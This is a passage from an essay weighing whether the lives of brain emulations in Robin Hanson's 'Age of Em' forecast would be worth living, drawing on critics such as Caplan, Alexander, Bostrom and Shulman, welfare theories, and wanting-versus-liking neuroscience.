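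He calls these weak predictions in his talks, and some are weaker than others. Almost any employer would want a worker who is reliable and does not panic. Being outgoing may help people today win clients and get through interviews, but a copy would arrive with a job and a team of old friends. Marriage may be partly a result of success, in which case employers would gain little by choosing married people.

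Ambition is a more serious problem for the forecast. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that many workaholics work hard to rise above other people, which would be difficult in a world with billions of copies of oneself. Employers might get more from somebody who enjoyed work less but was content to be nothing special. Caplan similarly asks in his review why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he argues, most of what Hanson says about emulations' social lives would be roughly the opposite of the truth. It is unclear whether such people could have good lives, but they would certainly not resemble the gold medallists Hanson has in mind.

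### How far to trust the forecast

Alexander admires the book but doubts that anyone can predict a society in this much detail. Hanson cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as a successful forecast of life a century later. Alexander checked its 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander sees the same kind of reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition would lead emulations to the best institutions. Hanson himself expects only that his analysis will be useful for at least 30% of situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% if nobody knows whether they hold.

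Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before AI, and so far he has been right. His reason was that engineers have usually found it easier to invent something new than to copy biology, as with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

Alexander objects to the social forecast because he expects employers to alter emulated minds. Psychiatric drugs can already reduce sexual desire or sharpen concentration. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects, and its operators could restore a saved copy if a change went wrong. He therefore expects employers to make such changes as soon as they can, until workers are unable to let their minds wander. The forecast would then lose friendship, love and time off, which account for most of its appeal.

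Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that Alexander underrates how useful these human traits are. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. Those who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to maintain. Breaks make workers more productive, however motivated they are. Hanson pointed to Alexander himself, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. He doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's interest in sex and keep his mind from wandering would make him much more productive overall, and thinks many copies of him, much as he is, would be in demand in an emulation economy.

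This is a good answer for managers, writers and others who work with people over many years, but it is less convincing for short-lived copies. The book cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour, a worker has lost about 6% and needs a six-minute break. But an employer could end the tired copy and start a rested one from a saved state, which is partly why Hanson expects many tasks to last about an hour. A copy with an hour to live also has little use for office politics. Usefulness is therefore a reason to expect rest and friendship mainly among emulations that carry on from day to day, and other copies would do most of the work.

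### The argument from past lives

Hanson's case for the value of these lives is scattered over talks, blog posts and the end of his book. It amounts to this:

1. Productive people tend to be happier than others, and emulations would be copies of very productive people.
2. Emulations would also escape hunger, sickness and grime, so the typical emulated life would be no worse than the typical human life in history.
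3. The typical human life in history was worth living.
4. So the typical emulated life would be worth living, and there would be trillions of them.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises, and the first is there to support the second.

There is good evidence that being happier makes people work better. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) ran experiments in which more than 700 people in all did a task for piece-rate pay. Participants who were chosen at random to be cheered up got about 12% more done. According to a Social Market Foundation briefing, they were given either a ten-minute comedy clip or drinks and snacks. In a further study, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less productive.

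Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2019), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect in a real workplace. They asked all the call-centre sales staff at British Telecom every week for six months how happy they were, and compared the answers with company records. Workers made around 13% more sales in weeks when they said they were happy. Good sales might have made them happy, so Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024) used differences in mood caused by the weather, which were unrelated to sales. Grey days lowered workers' mood more in call centres where they could see more of the weather. The researchers still found that happier workers sold more.

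These studies show that people work better when they are in a better mood. Hanson instead assumes that more productive people are happier than less productive people. That may well be true, but part of the reason could be that productive people today earn more and stand out from their colleagues. Their copies would earn close to subsistence wages and work alongside others just as able. Hanson thinks poverty would hurt less where nearly everyone is poor, which is true only to the extent that suffering depends on expectations.

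The studies better support his conclusion through employers' incentives. If a good mood adds 12% to output, competing employers would have a strong reason to keep their workers cheerful. An employer could even save a worker's mind on a cheerful morning and start every copy from there. Nobody has tested whether the gain would last for years, or whether it would be as large for people who already love their work. Output can also rise when misery only eases, so none of this shows that the workers would be above the zero point.

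Caplan disputes the second premise by asking why employers wouldn't threaten emulations with hunger, exhaustion and pain, and sometimes carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson answers in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever inflict pain today, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that they refrain because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and built the bomb. He is right that the rarity of pain among workers who can leave is little evidence about workers who can't. Emulations can therefore count on the comforts Hanson describes only if they can refuse work, so the argument depends on their legal rights. The premise also leaves out some things that even very poor people have usually had. For example, most people in history who reached adulthood raised children,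 but Hanson expects few emulations to do so.

Hanson defends the third premise by arguing that, unless emulated lives would be much worse than the typical life in history, anyone who thinks they would not be worth living must say the same of most lives ever lived. He calls it "incredible cultural arrogance" to think that the main lives worth living are those in one's own culture.

Researchers can't ask medieval peasants how they felt, but they can ask very poor people today. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey data showing that very poor people do not share the romantic idea that people enjoy life just as much on very little. This shows that poverty is bad for people, but it doesn't show that their lives are not worth living. Hanson prefers to look at what people did. A thousand years ago most people were subsistence farmers, and nearly all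 of them carried on with their lives. Those who gave up, he says, "didn't last very long, and everybody else found a way to get along". But this undermines his point, because if people who can't bear a way of life disappear from it, the ones who remain will be those able to carry on, whether their lives are good or not.

Ordinary people today can find it hard to say whether their lives have been worth living. In an online discussion of Hanson's views, a 56-year-old translator with a loving husband couldn't tell whether the good in her life outweighed the bad. She didn't want to die, but if somebody proposed creating another person to live the same life, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. Hanson's third premise is probably true by most people's standards, and it forces his critics to be consistent. But it is a judgement about billions of lives that nobody has measured, and his conclusion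 can be no more certain than the premise.

### More lives or better lives

The translator was commenting on an exchange between Hanson and Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford University researcher who had objected to a future of poor, short-lived copies. Hanson suggested that Armstrong must think the typical human life in history was not worth living, and must wish those people had never existed. Armstrong answered that he would prefer their lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them". He said he would welcome great changes, including a world without mathematicians, men or himself, if they were needed to avoid Hanson's future. He also said that a moral theory need not include a judgement of the past so long as it is consistent about the future.

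Other participants pressed Hanson to say whether he wanted this future. He said it depended on the alternative. Emulation sounded good to him compared with humanity carrying on as it is, because it would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway.

The disagreement is partly about how to combine people's welfare. On the total view, the better future is the one with the greater sum of welfare, while on the average view it is the one with more welfare per person. Suppose that ten humans each have a welfare of 8, on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living, and that emulation would add 1,000 people without affecting the ten.

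| Future | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 humans at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| The same humans and 1,000 emulations at 2 | 2,080 | about 2.1 |
| The same humans and 1,000 emulations at −1 | −920 | about −0.9 |

If the emulations' lives are at 2, the future that contains them is better than one with the humans alone on the total view, but worse on the average view. If their lives are at −1, it is worse on both. Because there would be trillions of emulations, it matters a great deal on the total view whether their lives fall just above or just below zero. A small mistake about the quality of a working day could lead someone to mistake an enormous harm for an enormous good. Supporters of the total view therefore have the strongest reason to want Hanson's third premise checked.

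Large numbers also mean that each life need not be very good for the total value to be high. Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias whether a workaholic's life is worth within a factor of ten of a typical human life. If each is worth a tenth as much but there are a thousand times as many workaholics, their lives have a hundred times the total value. Many people find this kind of reasoning hard to accept. On the total view, some huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are all excellent, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

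The average view also has odd results. It implies that creating a very happy person makes things worse if everyone else is happier still. And if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly less agony would count as an improvement. The view may not even favour Armstrong's side. Suppose the average includes everyone who has ever lived, and that 90 people with a welfare of 1 each lived before the ten humans. The average over all 100 is 1.7. Adding 1,000 emulations with a welfare of 2 each raises it to nearly 2, because their lives are better than most past lives, as Hanson claims.

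Hanson writes that a critic who thinks emulations would have poor lives must either care about something like average welfare or rate those lives below zero. This leaves out other views. Some philosophers hold that creating new people is neither good nor bad in itself, so only the effects on people who will exist anyway should count. Others hold that a new life improves the world only if it is well above zero. Armstrong's remark fits either view, and neither commits him to regretting his ancestors.

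In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson rated possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop any AI and eventually die out, and 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations. If biological humans died out a year into that age, he would still give it 4.9. Caplan wrote that he had expected and feared this answer. It is close to what the total view implies when emulations greatly outnumber humans, but Hanson gave the 5 because he thought a civilisation of emulations would have a decent chance of lasting.

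### Hanson's plea to look first

Hanson says he writes as an expert on facts, not values, and he accepts that many readers will hate the world he describes. He asks them to treat emulations as parents should treat children who have disappointed them. Parents sometimes disown a son for refusing to fight in a war, or a daughter for working for a cigarette company. Hanson argues that they should first study the child's life and opinions, and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their own deepest values or just an opinion they picked up. He notes that foragers despised farmers and farmers despised industrial society. He asks readers to find out what emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and to hear their criticisms of the present.

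Caplan calls this attitude "sweet grapes" in Econlib because Hanson seems to be persuading people that they will like whatever is coming. Alexander accepts that earlier generations would have been just as horrified by the present, but he sees no reason to approve in advance of whatever values later generations hold, since those values could be monstrous. He is willing to defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

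Hanson reasonably asks readers to study his forecast closely before judging it. If they still want to disown their descendants, he writes, he cannot confidently say they are wrong. He also advises readers to imagine asking emulations about their lives, but the answers may be skewed because employers would have chosen to copy people who did not complain.

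## The view that competition would remove what makes lives good

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation, accepts much of Hanson's economics but is far less hopeful about the result. Hanson assumes that emulated workers would stay recognisably human, whereas Bostrom asks what would happen if the competition that lowers their wages also kept altering their minds. He made the argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) and developed it in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

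Bostrom argues that people enjoy play, art, jokes and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and have children. But this enjoyment may not stay useful. In a population where the best earners make the most copies, a trait that lowers earnings on balance will become rare, however much it improves the lives of those who have it.

Competition could remove something that makes lives good even if it put people at only a small disadvantage. Suppose two clans of emulated lawyers start out equally large and differ only in that one spends 2% of its resources on music. If each round of copying leaves the unmusical clan 2% further ahead, the musical clan will make up 12% of the lawyers after 100 rounds and about one in a thousand after 350. This can happen even if nobody dislikes music. But if music refreshed the lawyers enough to raise their output by more than 2%, the unmusical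 clan would dwindle instead.

Bostrom considers one reason why pleasures that use up time and resources might last. Much human display, from dancing to wit, may advertise health and intelligence in a way that is hard to fake. Emulations would still need to show their abilities, but they might be able to do so with fewer resources. Banks already judge wealth by account statements rather than expensive suits, and auditors could test a copy in a simulated office or inspect its code. Bostrom therefore doubts that the need to show off would protect these pleasures. He proposes a single authority, which he calls a singleton, strong enough to stop or redirect the competition.

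He argues that nobody has given a good reason to be sure the pleasures of life will survive, but he does not predict that they will disappear. Scott Alexander is much more confident in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), where he writes that fierce competition, combined with the power to edit minds, must strip away everything that does not directly add to output. This claim is too strong, since love or a hobby can add to output indirectly, as Hanson later pointed out to him. Alexander thought it more likely, however, that a single power would take control and prevent such competition.

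### Joyless work, divided minds and the loss of experience

Bostrom's argument covers three kinds of loss, which can occur separately. In one, the workers are still whole, conscious minds, but all they do is drab, joyless work. In 2004 he imagined them toiling to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Competition might also divide minds into separate services. An emulated accountant might send arithmetic to a specialised program, then do the same with memory, planning and conversation. People can't do this now because each brain stores what it knows in its own format, so a piece of one brain can't replace a piece of another. If engineers developed a common format, renting the best planning module might be cheaper for everyone than running their own. The discussion guide in *Superintelligence 18* describes the result as minds that are less and less distinct as individuals.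 Eventually it might be unclear whose life was going well or badly, because no single mind would be doing the planning, remembering and feeling.

The most radical loss would be of experience itself. In a passage of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear first, because a complex artificial mind may be easier to motivate with an explicit ranking of outcomes than with feelings. Consciousness might follow, since unconscious AI could outcompete emulations, or emulations could become unconscious after many small modifications. The result would be what Bostrom calls "a Disneyland with no children", a rich and inventive economy with nobody in it to benefit.

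It isn't clear that selection could remove experience while keeping the ability to do skilled work. Nobody knows whether the processing that makes a good lawyer or engineer is always conscious. If it is, competition would preserve consciousness too. The route through AI looks more plausible than it did in 2014, because software not copied from a brain now does a great deal of skilled work, though whether such software has experiences is also disputed.

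For a hedonist, a later stage of these losses could be better than an earlier one. A world without experience has a total welfare of zero. That would be a terrible waste of what the world might have been, but better than trillions of conscious workers with lives below the zero point. How joyless work feels to the workers therefore matters more to total welfare than anything that comes after it.

### Would constant work be enjoyable?

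Bostrom warns readers not to judge such lives by imagining themselves at work forever without their families. Surveys of living people are slightly more relevant. Most people in most countries call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had good and bad feelings, the balance is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. But emulations might work much harder than these people, and would be free of illness, hunger and aching backs.

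He thinks such comparisons are mostly irrelevant, because operators could adjust an emulation's mood directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If investors controlled the adjustment, they would choose whichever mood earned them most, so the question is which mood makes people work best.

There are several reasons to think emulations would be happy. Employers would tend to copy people who already like working. Moderate happiness is common across many times and occupations, so it has presumably been useful, and may be useful to minds like ours in future. Beautiful surroundings would cost little. If the best state for most jobs is what Bostrom calls "joyful eagerness", the age of emulations could be close to paradise.

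Happiness may be common for a reason unrelated to work. Cheerful people seem healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which makes others want to know them, so evolution could have made people more cheerful than is efficient. Happy workers might also be prone to fanciful thinking, and an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might suit most jobs better. People seldom work as hard as they can, and when they do, it can hurt. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill who won't get a break for 49 years, and that break will be their death.

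In experiments, participants who had been cheered up got about 12% more done, which counts against the gloomier possibility. But the experiments compared people in a good mood with people in an ordinary one, over a short task. Nobody has compared cheerful workers with anxious ones over decades in jobs where a single error has serious consequences. The best mood probably also differs between jobs, perhaps between a novelist's and a safety inspector's.

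Bostrom's argument also overstates the role of investors' choices. When two moods are equally productive, competition favors neither, and almost anyone who cared about the worker would pick the pleasant one. Misery would spread only if it was more productive than every tolerable alternative, or if nobody checked whether it was. Bostrom would like some person or institution to have the power to step in if things went wrong, and emulations to be able to end their own lives if those lives became permanently worse than nothing.

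### Wanting and liking

If an emulation could end its life but chooses to keep working, that is weaker evidence than it seems that its life is good, because someone can want something without liking it. Hanson relies on this kind of evidence when he points out that most poor people in history kept living.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review by two researchers, describes how experiments on taste convinced them that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, does not produce the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. They and other neuroscientists had once thought it did. Rats, monkeys and human babies make similar faces when they taste something sweet, and different ones when they taste something bitter, so researchers can measure liking without relying on what an animal chooses. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their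 Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), adults given drugs that block dopamine receptors enjoyed food, cocaine and heroin as much as before but reported less desire for more.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced a much wider gap between wanting and liking. They made certain cells in rats' central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, respond to light. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave electric shocks, and shone a laser into its brain whenever it came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the rod a few times and then kept away. Over three days, they averaged fewer than two shocks a day, while rats whose cells did respond averaged about 14. The stimulated rats hovered over the rod, chewed it, and climbed over a barrier to get to it. When the researchers turned off the laser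 on the fourth day, rats in which it had stimulated only one type of cell received about two shocks.

About 40% of the rats didn't turn on the laser when they could do so without a shock, even though they had been drawn to the rod almost as strongly as the others. This is evidence against the explanation that the laser felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it.

It is harder to show that the shocks still hurt. In an earlier version of the experiment, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, saw stimulated rats flinch and pull away from each shock as control rats did, then return for another. This suggests that the laser did not dull the pain. But flinching is a reflex, and on the first day of the 2025 experiment the stimulated rats spent only about a tenth as long as control rats kicking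 bedding at the rod, which is how rats respond to a threat. (On later days the control rats mostly stopped doing this and simply kept away.) The laser may have made the shocks less frightening as well as making the rod attractive. The experiment is strong evidence that an animal can pursue something without getting pleasure from it, but weaker evidence about exactly what the rats felt.

An emulation that behaved like these rats would pass every behavioural test of whether its life was worth living. It would seek out its work, overcome obstacles to reach it, and return after every bad day. Employers pay for effort, which depends on wanting, so they would have a reason to care about liking only if it improved the work.

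This is much less worrying for a faithful copy of someone who loves their job. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that people normally want things because they find them rewarding, and that they come to want things they don't enjoy mainly through illness, addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. If a copy of a contented lawyer asks for more contract work, it therefore probably enjoys the work. But if an operator turned up the copy's drive, that would also be artificial interference, and the copy's eagerness would then be poor evidence of enjoyment.

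### Wants shaped by having few options

Even someone who likes what they want may like it only because they have never had much else. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He pointed out that people with very little may learn to be satisfied with little, and though their satisfaction is real, they are still deprived.

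Unlike the fox, Hanson's workers need not have lowered their hopes. Cora, the lawyer in the earlier example who would work for $15,000 a year, wanted little even before the wage fell, and lenders copied her for that reason. The copying changed what lawyers as a group wanted without changing any one person, so nobody in the last generation of lawyers need have given up anything.

This makes her contentment more trustworthy than the fox's. One way to check it is to give a copy of Cora plenty of money and a year off, with friends and things to do, and see whether she goes back to contract law at her old wage. If she does, her contentment did not come from a lack of options, but if she starts to regret the years she spent working, it probably did. An emulation could take this test more easily than a human could, because a copy could try the other life while the original carried on. The test would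 fail for a copy whose operator had removed its capacity to enjoy anything else, since it would go back to work no matter how much it was missing.

Philosophers have argued about a purer case, in which someone designs a mind to enjoy serving others. Steve Petersen defended making such minds in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007). He argued that if a robot truly wants to do chores and finds them fulfilling, its maker has not wronged it, because there was no earlier robot whose other plans the maker frustrated. He added that people do not choose their basic desires either.

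Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied in 2020 with the case of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers make it glad to die by diving into the sun for science. They hold that a mind with the moral status of a person should be able to appreciate its own worth and explore values other than those its makers gave it. Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025) that designing such minds to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In "Against Designing 'Safe' and 'Aligned' AI Persons", Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that the delight of such servants does not make it right to create them and comparing them to a race of slaves who think nothing of themselves.

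These arguments apply unevenly to emulations. Bales's objection applies only weakly to a lender who finds Cora and copies her, because her wants came from her own upbringing and not from the lender. It applies much more strongly once an operator starts altering copies to make them more eager to work. Schwitzgebel's objection is about the kind of population someone creates, so it might apply even if every worker were an unaltered copy. But a worker can want to work without being servile. Hanson's lawyer works to pay for her own hardware and could think very highly of herself, provided the law lets her leave.

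Even if all this is true, it doesn't show that a willing servant has low welfare. Someone can be wronged by the way they came to exist and still have a good life. Philosophers who object to willing servitude mostly argue that creating such minds would be wrong, while Hanson claims that the minds would be glad to exist.

### What the theories of welfare say

The theories of welfare give different answers depending on what has happened inside the worker.

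| Worker | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys its work and wants nothing else | a good life | a good life, unless the theory excludes wants formed under pressure | some achievement, but little else of value |
| Feels driven to work but does not enjoy it | an empty or bad life | a good life on simple versions | achievement without pleasure, and little else |
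| Works without any experience | no welfare | usually no welfare, though some versions allow it | usually no welfare |

Preference theorists have the most to explain. The simplest version of their view implies that the rats at the electrified rod were doing well, because they were getting what they pursued. Most preference theorists would rather count only the wants that someone would keep if they were well informed and had formed them freely. This test excludes the driven worker's wants, and may exclude those of a worker whose operator trimmed its interests. It still counts Cora's desire to work if she returns after her year off.

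Hedonists would call the contented worker's life good even if an operator had shaped the worker's wants, a conclusion many people will find hard to accept. Objective-list theorists can say that something is missing, but they must then explain why friendship or art would be good for a mind that has no use for either. This may be easier to explain for a copied person than for a designed mind, because the copy remembers childhood friends and still has a human brain that responds to company.

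### Hanson's reply that brains are too tangled to redesign

Hanson grants that he can give no long-term assurances. His reply to Bostrom concerns the period he forecasts, in which he expects emulations to feel much as people do. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that emulations will inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" of evolution, including desires that no longer serve any purpose. Copying such code is much easier than removing one part without breaking the rest.

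In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and are more likely to become less interested in art, sex or parenting. He expects the most deeply embedded features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals.

Rafal Smigrodzki challenged this on a mailing list in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), arguing that brains are modular, meaning that an engineer could change their parts separately. Brain implants can move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. A brain also organises itself from a fairly small set of rules, so engineers might learn the rules without decoding every memory. Hanson answered that one success with limbs does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software.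 He noted that programmers regularly try to tidy up old software and have only limited success.

Hanson is right that understanding a brain well enough to rebuild it could take a very long time, but an operator can improve something by trial and error without understanding it. If an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, an operator could try a thousand different changes for a subjective week each for about $190,000. At a thousand times human speed, each trial would take ten minutes, and checking for harm that appears only after 20 years would take about a week of clock time. One commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that a mind that did the same work with 10% less processing could take over a whole industry, and its developers could charge a share of every copy's wages.

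According to the reviewer Peter McCluskey, Hanson allows for such gains to come fairly quickly, at most doubling IQ, before further changes bring diminishing returns. Hanson also argues that improvements of this size would have little effect on his forecast. McCluskey found his reasons somewhat plausible but expected them to convince few sceptics. Diminishing returns do seem likely, since most random changes to a complicated system do harm and there are far too many possible combinations to search. Trial and error therefore works well for finding adjustments but poorly for finding a new design.

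Hanson thinks deep redesign of emulated minds is far off, which would protect emulations from some of Bostrom's losses more than others. Splitting a mind into interchangeable services, or removing its consciousness, would require such redesign. Joyless work would require only a little more drive and a little less interest in everything else, and Hanson already expects some of these adjustments.

Hanson also does not say in his reply what would happen after the age of emulations, which he expects to be brief in clock time. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, suggests that it may soon give way to something far more radical, possibly including the outcomes Bostrom described in 2004. Someone could therefore accept everything Hanson says about the early period and still agree with Bostrom about where it leads.

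For the early period, the most useful evidence would show how separately the brain controls feeling, drive and skill. Some findings in rats favour Bostrom. Nguyen and Berridge created the attraction to the rod by stimulating a single type of cell in one small region, and stimulating two other types there didn't create it. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes several small areas where drugs or light can make sweet tastes more pleasant. Wanting and liking both seem to have local controls, and rats and humans probably share many of them. If so, some of the feelings that Hanson expects to last longest may be among the easiest to adjust.

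Other results favour Hanson. The stimulation that drew rats to the rod made rats more fearful when Warlow and colleagues used it while teaching them to expect an unavoidable shock. When they paired it with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the paired reward and largely ignored the other. Stimulation that attracts an animal in one setting, frightens it in another, and narrows its interests to a single object would be hard to use on a lawyer who has to weigh many things at once.

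None of these experiments tested whether an animal with altered drive could still do complicated work. A good test would leave the change in place for months and measure memory, judgement and behaviour towards other animals, along with signs of liking. If researchers could raise drive without raising liking or harming the animal's abilities and social behaviour, employers of emulations could probably do the same early on. An emulation's eagerness to work would then be little evidence about its welfare. If every such change also damaged the animal's judgement or social behaviour, employers would have a strong reason to leave their workers' feelings largely unchanged.

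## The view that digital minds could be much happier than humans

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how engineers could improve a digital mind's welfare for its own sake, rather than to get more work out of it. They conclude that a digital mind, whether copied from a brain or designed, could get far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. They call such a being a super-beneficiary.

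The idea comes from an objection to utilitarianism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick considered this result absurd. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such a being, and they list nine ways to do it, so their conclusion could hold even if several fail.

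### Numbers, cost and speed

Like Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to multiply quickly and to be cheap to run. They imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. They also expect digital minds to be able to think at least thousands of times faster than humans.

It is tempting to multiply 120 by a speed of 1,000 and conclude that digital minds would get 120,000 times as much life from the same budget. But if cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson estimates, the extra speed adds nothing to the total. Suppose a budget can support 1,000 humans for a year:

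| Who receives the budget | Individuals | Subjective years each | Total subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Emulations at human speed | 120,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| Emulations at 1,000 times human speed | 120 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

Speed changes how much life one individual can have. A rich emulation could buy a thousand extra years, which no human can do. Fast minds would be better value than slow ones only if some of their costs, such as memory, did not rise with speed. Better experiences would raise total welfare further. If each emulated year were ten times as good as a human one, the emulations would get 1,200 times as much welfare as the humans.

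The factor of 120 is only an illustration. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep than humans. Recent hardware prices support his doubts. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, says in his *Digital People FAQ* that a computer capable of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second costs about $10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation would need 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which would cost $1 billion at that price. Hardware would have to become thousands of times cheaper before an emulation cost less than a human.

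The argument from speed also faces a philosophical objection. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) denies that a pain is worse just because it feels longer. On one theory of what this feeling consists of, people's thoughts speed up in a crisis, which makes outside events seem slow. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt as if a few seconds lasted five minutes. Mogensen finds this theory plausible, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are faster relative to the outside world. He argues that a theory based on how the senses process information gives no better reason.

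If only clock time counts, the 120 fast emulations in the table get 120 years of pleasure, compared with 1,000 for the humans. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take the opposite view, that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience.

It is easier to believe that the badness of a pain depends on how long it seems to last than on how long it lasts by the clock. Suppose an emulation has an hour-long headache. If its operator ran it a thousand times more slowly, the headache would last six weeks by the clock, but the emulation would have the same thoughts and describe the pain in the same words. Mogensen rejects arguments from digital copies of experiences, but it is hard to accept that the slow headache is a thousand times worse. His objection to counting subjective time also applies mainly to pleasure and pain.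 A fast emulation would still learn and achieve more in a clock year than a slow one.

### Better feelings, easier wants and larger minds

Shulman and Bostrom's other routes to greater happiness depend on the kind of mind. Human enjoyment evolved to aid reproduction, so it has limits. Food is less enjoyable on a full stomach, boredom dulls most pleasures, and only a few people can enjoy high status. A designed mind could be free of these limits and stay in a good mood. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. A hedonist could accept that, but anyone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods would consider it a poor life.

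Designed minds might also feel pleasures more intense than any human can. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its future offspring in moments, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. Shulman and Bostrom infer that natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and that engineers could make pleasures as strong as the worst suffering. The evolutionary argument may explain why human pleasures are relatively weak, but it doesn't show that stronger ones are possible.

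Mathers doubts that some minds can feel more intensely than others, partly because nobody knows how to compare the feelings of two individuals. One commenter suggested starting from a digital copy of a human brain and making a series of changes intended to intensify its experiences. The emulation could report on each change, though the commenter wasn't sure its reports would be reliable.

According to preference theorists, a mind would do well if its wants were easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button once. Some theorists would say that such odd wants don't count. But engineers could also give a mind ordinary wants, such as love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

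It is less clear that a mind could have superhumanly strong preferences. Standard decision theory uses numbers called utilities to represent how an agent chooses between options, including gambles. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a million changes none of its choices, so larger numbers do not mean stronger preferences. Shulman and Bostrom accept that comparing the strength of two minds' preferences requires something more, perhaps the emotion behind them. Mathers replies that Shulman and Bostrom give little reason to think designed minds would have stronger preferences in this sense.

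Objective-list theories count goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral virtue toward welfare. A designed mind could know more than any human, keep deeper friendships for longer, and pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation. It could even start life with perfect moral motivation and never do wrong. Mathers asks whether a mind built to excel at one of these goods would have much of the others.

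Shulman and Bostrom's last route is to change the size of the mind. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, a budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds would be the best value only by coincidence. The human brain's structure is probably not ideal either, because much of it handles detailed vision, yet blind people can be just as aware as sighted people.

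### What a copied brain could gain

Only some of these routes are open to an emulation that nobody has altered.

| Route | Unaltered emulation | Designed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reproduction | yes | yes |
| Low cost of living | yes, if hardware becomes cheap enough | yes, perhaps cheaper still |
| Speed | yes | yes |
| More pleasant moods | partly, through good surroundings or by copying cheerful people | yes |
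| Wider range of feeling | no | perhaps |
| Cheap preferences | partly, by copying people who want little | yes |
| Stronger preferences | no | unclear |
| More of the listed goods | partly, through longer and faster lives | yes |
| Larger or smaller minds | no | yes |

An operator could try to find more ways to make an emulation happier by editing it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that biological humans would be harder to improve than newly designed minds because drugs and brain surgery are expensive and radical changes might destroy a person's identity. Editing an emulation might avoid much of this expense, but an emulation that can no longer be bored or sad may not be the same person who agreed to the scan.

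Engineers may not know how to make the changes either. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky notes that an emulation's personality might be much harder to change than its virtual body. If brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks, the largest gains would go to minds designed from scratch.

An unaltered emulation would have roughly human feelings, though it could live longer, run faster and avoid illness. Designed minds might get much more welfare from the same hardware. Emulations would then be in much the same position as biological humans, holding resources that could benefit other minds more.

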